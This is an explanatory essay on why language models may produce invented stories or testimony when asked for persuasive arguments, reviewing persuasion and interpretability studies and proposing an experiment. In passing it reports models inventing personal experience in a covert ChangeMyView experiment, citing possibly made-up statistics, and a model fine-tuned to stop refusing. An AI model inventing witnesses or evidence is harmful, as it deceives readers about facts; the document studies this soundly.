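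A stock name is riskier in invented testimony than in open fiction. If a leaflet presents Elias Thorne as a shopkeeper whose shop flooded, a suspicious resident can search for the name and find that it also belongs to a clockmaker, a librarian and several lighthouse keepers.

No experiment appears to have tested whether stock characters make a story less persuasive. Three readers, one of them a study author, compared stories with and without speculative naming. Eight comparisons between the strict version and ordinary stories produced a winner, and the readers preferred the strict version's names in six of them, which could easily be chance. They judged the names, the creativity and which story they would rather read, but not whether a story changed their minds.

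A direct test could change only the cobbler's name in the story from Harnby. Some readers would get Elias Thorne, and others would get an equally unfamiliar surname with a first name common in the region. Half of each group would first read several other stories by the same model, because any harm from the name may appear only after readers have met Elias before. The researchers would then measure support for the levy and, at the very end, ask readers who they thought had written the story.

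## Why would a model write fiction when an argument was wanted?

Suppose the Harnby campaign asks a model for an argument for the flood-barrier levy and gets four paragraphs about a widowed baker watching the river from her window. Drift into fiction occurs when a request calls for reasons and evidence and the model produces an invented story. It differs from invented testimony, where the text still argues for its claim but relies on a witness who doesn't exist.

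No study appears to have counted how often models write fiction when asked for an argument. The closest evidence, from research that labels the strategies models use to persuade, shows no sign of a general drift into fiction. There is even less evidence about the causes, and most of it comes from experiments designed to study other questions.

### What models do by default

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations in which a user asked one of five models about marketing, politics, mental health or everyday science. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to be persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, then labelled each reply with up to three strategies from a list of 40. The researchers also labelled 372 comments people wrote on Reddit about the same questions. In the table, "about" marks figures calculated from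 the differences the researchers report.

| Strategy | Models, ordinary prompt | Models told to persuade | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Framing (showing something in a chosen light) | 34.3% | about 53% | about 5% |
| Inviting the reader to reflect | about 21% | 3.7% | about 3% |

When told to persuade, the models reasoned more. On these questions, they also used testimony from non-experts, such as personal anecdotes, 7.8 percentage points less often than people did.

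Poungpeth and colleagues give no figure for storytelling, but they found a logical appeal in 77.4% of the persuasive replies, so at most roughly 23% can have been stories with no reasoning. The true share is probably far lower, because a reply without logic could instead offer statistics or encouragement. Shorter stories could have been missed, since a two-sentence anecdote among several reasons might not count as one of a reply's top three strategies. The labels are also rough, as only about 58% of those Gemini assigned in a test matched an expert's.

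Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had seven models argue for claims from debate sites and ChangeMyView. Both small and large models relied mostly on evidence, credibility and impact (stressing why something matters). But the study sorted arguments into only eight strategies, and storytelling was not one of them, so a story would have been counted as emotion, impact or even evidence. The audience was also another language model, which keeps asking for evidence in the published examples, and a model asked for data will usually offer some.

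Both results fit the earlier finding by Verma and colleagues that GPT-3.5 Turbo's plain arguments contained none of the set phrases that signal personal experience. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

### Almost empty prompts

If models are strongly inclined to write fiction, they should do so when a prompt asks for nothing in particular. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models openings such as "Actually,", "Let's break this down." or just a punctuation mark. They left out the chat template, the hidden markers that normally show a model where the user's message begins and ends. A language model then sorted the 256,000 outputs by topic.

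Llama models wrote literary text more often than any other kind, but it made up only 9.1% of their output. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of cases and mathematics in 24.6%. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion more often than the others did (4.6%), and Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. The label "literature" also covers writing about books, so fiction made up less than 9.1% of the Llama models' output.

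These habits are weak evidence of how a model handles a real request. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, yet Kwon and Zou note that it is not necessarily worse than other models on tests of legal knowledge. The topics also depended on the opening words, with phrases like "This article presents" leading to more text about medicine and biology. When the researchers put the chat template back, models often replied with a short question, such as "What would you like to think through step by step?" Someone who sends a chatbot a very vague request may therefore get a question back before any story.

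### Ambiguous words

The simplest explanation for an unwanted story is that the request allowed one. "Narrative" can mean a story, but also a line of explanation, as when journalists discuss a government's economic narrative. "Compelling" and "bring it to life" can apply to an essay or a thriller. If a campaigner asks for "a compelling narrative for the levy" and gets the story about the baker, the model has not drifted in the strict sense, though the campaign still has no argument. If this explanation is right, unwanted stories should cluster around such words and mostly disappear when the request names a genre.

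The best evidence that one word can matter this much comes from Liu and colleagues, who combined 90 topics, from a dog to infinity, with five phrasings such as "Write" and "Give me". They used each of the 450 combinations once to ask for "a story" and once to ask for "an explanation". Two other models rated the responses from 1 to 5 on the three parts of narrativity.

| Model and request | Agency | Events | World |
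|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, story | 3.80 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B, explanation | 2.17 | 1.78 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, story | 4.05 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explanation | 1.78 | 1.49 | 1.96 |

Agency changed most, by 2.27 points in Llama. Asking for an explanation mainly removed the central character, while some sense of place remained.

However, both nouns in these pairs are clear. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with "compelling", "powerful" or "narrative", the words suspected of prompting fiction. Doing so would take little work, since the topics and rating instructions already exist.

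### Role-play instructions

A prompt can also assign the model a role. If roles cause drift into fiction, a role with a life history, such as "You are a baker on Weir Street", should produce more stories than a role defined by expertise, such as "You are a hydrologist". The model practically has to invent details to answer as the baker, but it can answer as the hydrologist by giving reasons.

Two results fit this prediction but are weak tests of it. Poungpeth and colleagues used a persuasive prompt that gave the model the role of an expert in simplifying complex information, and logical appeals became more common. The prompt for the covert experiment on ChangeMyView let models make up a persona, and well over half of the published comments claimed personal experience. But the two prompts differed in almost everything else, and a selection step determined which ChangeMyView comments people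 saw. To isolate the effect of the role, researchers would have to change only the role in the request.

### Story-heavy training data

Models learn from novels, fan fiction and personal blogs as well as from editorials. If this causes the drift into fiction, models trained on more stories should drift more, and they should already drift before post-training.

Pretraining data may contain less storytelling than people assume. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* covers about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open collection of more than 3 trillion tokens. Three quarters of the sample came from passages that a program had flagged as probable narrative. Even so, scores for agency, which included a character's feelings, thoughts and conflicts, clustered near 1 on a five-point scale. Dates and place names were common, but most of the text did not centre on a character.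 Unfiltered web text is presumably even less story-like.

Stories are also spread unevenly across sources. Reddit posts and old books from Project Gutenberg scored high for conflict and for showing events from a person's point of view, while Wikipedia scored low on both. Personal blogs, product reviews and comment sections also tended to present events from one person's point of view. People give opinions in these places, so a model could learn from them that someone who disagrees starts with a personal experience. That would explain why a model invents testimony inside an argument better than why it writes a whole story instead of an argument.

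The researchers did not connect any of this to what models write. They suggest training models on different mixtures of text, which would test the connection directly. Even a large share of fiction in the training text need not cause drift, because the request also affects what the model writes. Llama, for instance, wrote text with little narrativity when Liu and colleagues asked it for explanations.

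### Rewards for vivid prose

The people and models that compare answers during post-training may more often pick those with concrete detail and a sympathetic character. Training would then make such answers more likely, even when a plain list of reasons would do. If so, replies to the same request for an argument should become more story-like from one stage of post-training to the next.

No study seems to have measured that. Two studies have tracked persuasion through training and found no shift towards stories, but neither tested for one.

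Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. They began with a small Llama model already trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests. Training it further on example arguments made its texts more persuasive, by 0.30 standard deviations. Later training on preferences added almost nothing (0.03). The preference data ranked arguments by how far they had moved earlier readers, so vivid writing could raise an argument's rank only by making it more persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues did not score the texts for narrativity, so the study does not show whether either stage made them more story-like.

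Cheng and You used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how far the listening model moved towards the claim. Over three rounds of discussion, a small Llama model's average gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. Their examples suggest that it learned to supply more information. Before training, it defended the claim that heated ice melts with a general appeal to thermodynamics. Afterwards, it gave the melting point and described the effects of salt and pressure, without introducing any characters. It also wrongly said that the melting point rises as the ice warms.

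But the listener was told that it was not easily manipulated and that its aim was a correct opinion, so it was likely to reward information. Human raters might reward something else, since most preference ratings in Klinge and colleagues' study favoured the model's more sentimental stories. But that study compared stories only with other stories, so it can't show that raters would choose a story over an argument.

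### Narrative components inside small models

Another approach is to look for what changes inside a model when it tells a story. Liu and colleagues did this in three small models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They examined attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, the individual units that process it. They also examined features, which are patterns of activity identified by a separate tool called a sparse autoencoder. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so the autoencoder describes the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands, each of which ideally has a single meaning.

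The search for narrative components went as follows.

1. The researchers ran 13,530 passages through each model and recorded the average activity of every component.
2. They kept the components whose activity rose with a passage's narrativity, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5. In Llama these were 28 heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 features, the last being about 0.1% of all its features.
3. They disabled these components and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token in 394 other passages, which people had rated for narrativity.
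4. They repeated the test with equal numbers of randomly chosen components.

Disabling a head or a neuron means setting its output to zero. For features, the researchers subtracted each one's contribution from the model's activity at every token:

new activity = old activity − sum of (strength of each feature × its pattern)

If these components matter particularly for stories, disabling them should increase prediction error most on the most story-like passages. For Llama's features, the correlation between narrativity and added error was 0.84, compared with 0.04 for random features. It was 0.65 for neurons and only 0.27 for attention heads.

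Disabling the features also changed what the models wrote. Across all 900 prompts, Llama's scores fell by 1.53 points for agency, 1.20 for events and 1.03 for world, while disabling random features lowered them by at most 0.11. Three of the researchers then compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories without knowing which was which. In 78 pairs, a majority judged the version with random features disabled to be more story-like.

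Turning off the features most closely tied to agency had the largest effect. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama model described a rider who swerves to avoid a car and hits a pothole. With the agency features off, it wrote that "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience" and went on to the first step. Subtracting the reported drops from the original scores gives Llama's stories an average narrativity of about 1.5, below the 1.7 of its ordinary explanations.

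Some of that drop occurred because disabling narrative features damaged Llama's output. The model sometimes repeated one sentence over and over, or replied "I don't know what to write about a disappearance." But when Liu and colleagues left out repetitive and very short outputs, disabling all the narrative features still had about as large an effect.

In these models, a small set of features can turn a requested story into an explanation. Drift into fiction would require the opposite change, which nobody has shown. The researchers left amplifying these features to future work, and all their prompts named the genre. It is also uncertain what the features detect, because automatic descriptions of many of them mention only punctuation and sentence endings. The largest of the three models has 8 billion parameters, and none had gone through post-training, so the results may not hold for the much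 larger chatbots that people ask for arguments.

### Gaps in knowledge

Harnby is a fictional town, so a model has no facts about it unless the prompt supplies them. Without them, the model might invent plausible events, such as a flooded bakery. If this causes the drift into fiction, unwanted stories should be more common for obscure subjects and rarer when the prompt includes facts.

In 2024, Sui and colleagues called models' false statements confabulation, a way of filling gaps by making a coherent story, and found that false outputs were more story-like than true ones. If narrative components help to fill gaps, disabling them should make a model less inclined to choose false answers. Liu and colleagues tried this on three tests. The table shows how disabling the components changed the percentage of correct choices, compared with disabling random features, with 95% margins.

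| Test | Correct choice | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The true answer over popular misconceptions | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
| FaithDial | A reply that keeps to the supplied facts | −2.0 ± 1.2 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| BEGIN | Replies that the source supports | +0.5 ± 1.6 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |

Only the TruthfulQA results support the idea, and they are weak. Gemma started at 25.0%, barely above the 22.6% expected from guessing. A model may also have read a popular misconception many times, so choosing it is not really gap-filling. FaithDial is closer to the problem in Harnby, because its false replies depart from facts given to the model. There, Gemma did slightly worse without its narrative features. In all three tests the models chose between ready-made answers, so nobody knows whether they would have invented fewer events in their own writing.

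A model can also fill a gap in its knowledge without telling a story. In one of Cheng and You's examples, the listener asks for data on how the law punishes different kinds of harm. DeepSeek-R1 replies with average prison terms, a 2017 study from the University of Washington and a suicide statistic from the CDC, the American public health agency. Cheng and You do not report checking whether any of these are real. If they are not, the model filled the gap with made-up evidence rather than a story. Missing knowledge might therefore explain why a model invents something, but not why it invents a character such as a baker rather than a statistic.

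### Rewriting an ambiguous request

Of the possible causes, the user controls the wording, the role and the supply of facts. The following request leaves all three loose:

> You're a Harnby local. Write a compelling narrative about why the flood barrier matters. Really bring it to life.

A story about the baker would be a perfectly good answer to it. If the campaign wants an argument, it could write this instead:

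> Write an argument of about 300 words for a leaflet.
>
> Claim: Residents of Harnby should vote for the flood-barrier levy.
>
> Support: Give reasons, and take every figure from the facts below. Where a reason needs a fact that is not there, write "[source needed]".
>
> Examples: You may use one invented example of up to two sentences. Begin it with "Imagine" and do not name anyone. Do not invent quotations or claim personal experience.
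>
> Facts: The levy is £48 a year per household for 12 years. The 2020 flood entered 212 homes and shops despite sandbags. Engineers estimate that the barrier would have protected 190 of them.

The first line fixes the genre with a noun that has one likely meaning here, and readers expect reasons in a leaflet. The claim is a sentence that someone can agree or disagree with. "Why the flood barrier matters" is only a topic, so a story about kind neighbours would fit it.

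The line on examples allows a hypothetical baker, whom readers will recognize as hypothetical, but not a named character like Maureen Tuck. It also gives the model something acceptable to write. If the line only banned bakers, the model might write about a florist instead, much as models that could no longer use the name Elias began to overuse other names.

"[source needed]" gives the model an alternative to inventing a fact, and shows the campaign what it still has to look up. The prompt no longer gives the model the role of a local, because the model has no memories of the flood to draw on, as a local would. If the leaflet needs a local tone, the prompt can describe it, for example as "plain and friendly, for people who resent the cost".

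A campaign that wants both a story and an argument can ask for them separately, which also makes each easier to check. Nobody has tested whether this wording prevents drift, and a model can still ignore any part of it.

### An experiment that would measure drift

An experiment could measure how often models drift into fiction and test several causes at once. It would use 100 claims, half about well-known policies and half about invented places like Harnby. Every request would ask for an argument, but four other details would vary independently.

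| Detail | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "an argument" | "a compelling argument" |
| Role | None | "You are someone this policy affects" |
| Facts | Six relevant facts | None |
| Examples | The rule from the Harnby leaflet | No rule |

Four details with two versions each make 16 requests per claim, or 1,600 responses from each model. Half of them, 800, would contain any given version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in drift from 1% to 3%, researchers need about

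7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.02² ≈ 764

responses per version, where 7.84 is the usual constant for that chance and a 5% significance level. Since every claim appears in all 16 forms, a subject that naturally invites stories can't favour one version over another. The word "narrative" needs a separate comparison, because a story in reply to it may be what the user wanted.

Researchers would then split each response into five-sentence passages, the same length as those in the dataset behind the ratings, and have a model score each passage using Liu and colleagues' instructions. They would score passages separately because an average over the whole text could hide a story in the opening paragraphs. Any cut-off for calling a passage a story is partly arbitrary, so it makes sense to report the scores as well. Nabhani and colleagues reported both for ChangeMyView comments. Comments above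 their cut-off had 86% higher odds of changing the poster's mind, and the analysis using scores gave a similar result.

Readers who don't know which request produced a text would judge whether the characters and events in each flagged passage are invented, whether the text says so, and how much of the response still gives reasons. A response would count as drift if an invented story takes up most of it. Shorter inventions presented as real would count separately, as invented testimony. Because the towns are invented, readers wouldn't need to check whether their residents, such as a baker in Harnby, are real.

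Human readers are essential for checking flagged responses if drift is rare. Suppose that 0.5% of responses are stories and that the scoring model flags all of them, but also wrongly flags 2% of the arguments. The measured rate would be about 2.5%, and four out of five flagged responses would be false alarms. Readers should also check some unflagged responses for stories that the scoring model missed.

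The plainest request needs more responses, because how often it produces fiction shows whether drift is a problem. Thirty responses to each of the 100 claims would give 3,000. If none were fiction and the responses were independent, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%, since the upper 95% limit after finding no cases is about 3 divided by the number of responses. Responses to the same request tend to resemble each other, so the real limit would be somewhat higher.

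Testing the effects of training requires an open model whose developer has released a version from each stage of training. If the drift into fiction appears only after training on preferences, the rewards are the more likely cause. If the pre-trained version also drifts, that would point to the data. The pre-trained version may not follow instructions, so researchers would need to give it an opening to continue, such as "The following essay argues that". To show that the stories in the data are responsible, they would still have to train models on mixtures with more and less fiction.

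With an open model, researchers could also record the narrative features while the model writes its first sentence, to see whether they activate before a story is visible in the text. They could then amplify the agency features during a plain request for an argument. If the model wrote a story instead, and amplifying random features by the same amount had no such effect, that would show that the agency features can cause drift into fiction.
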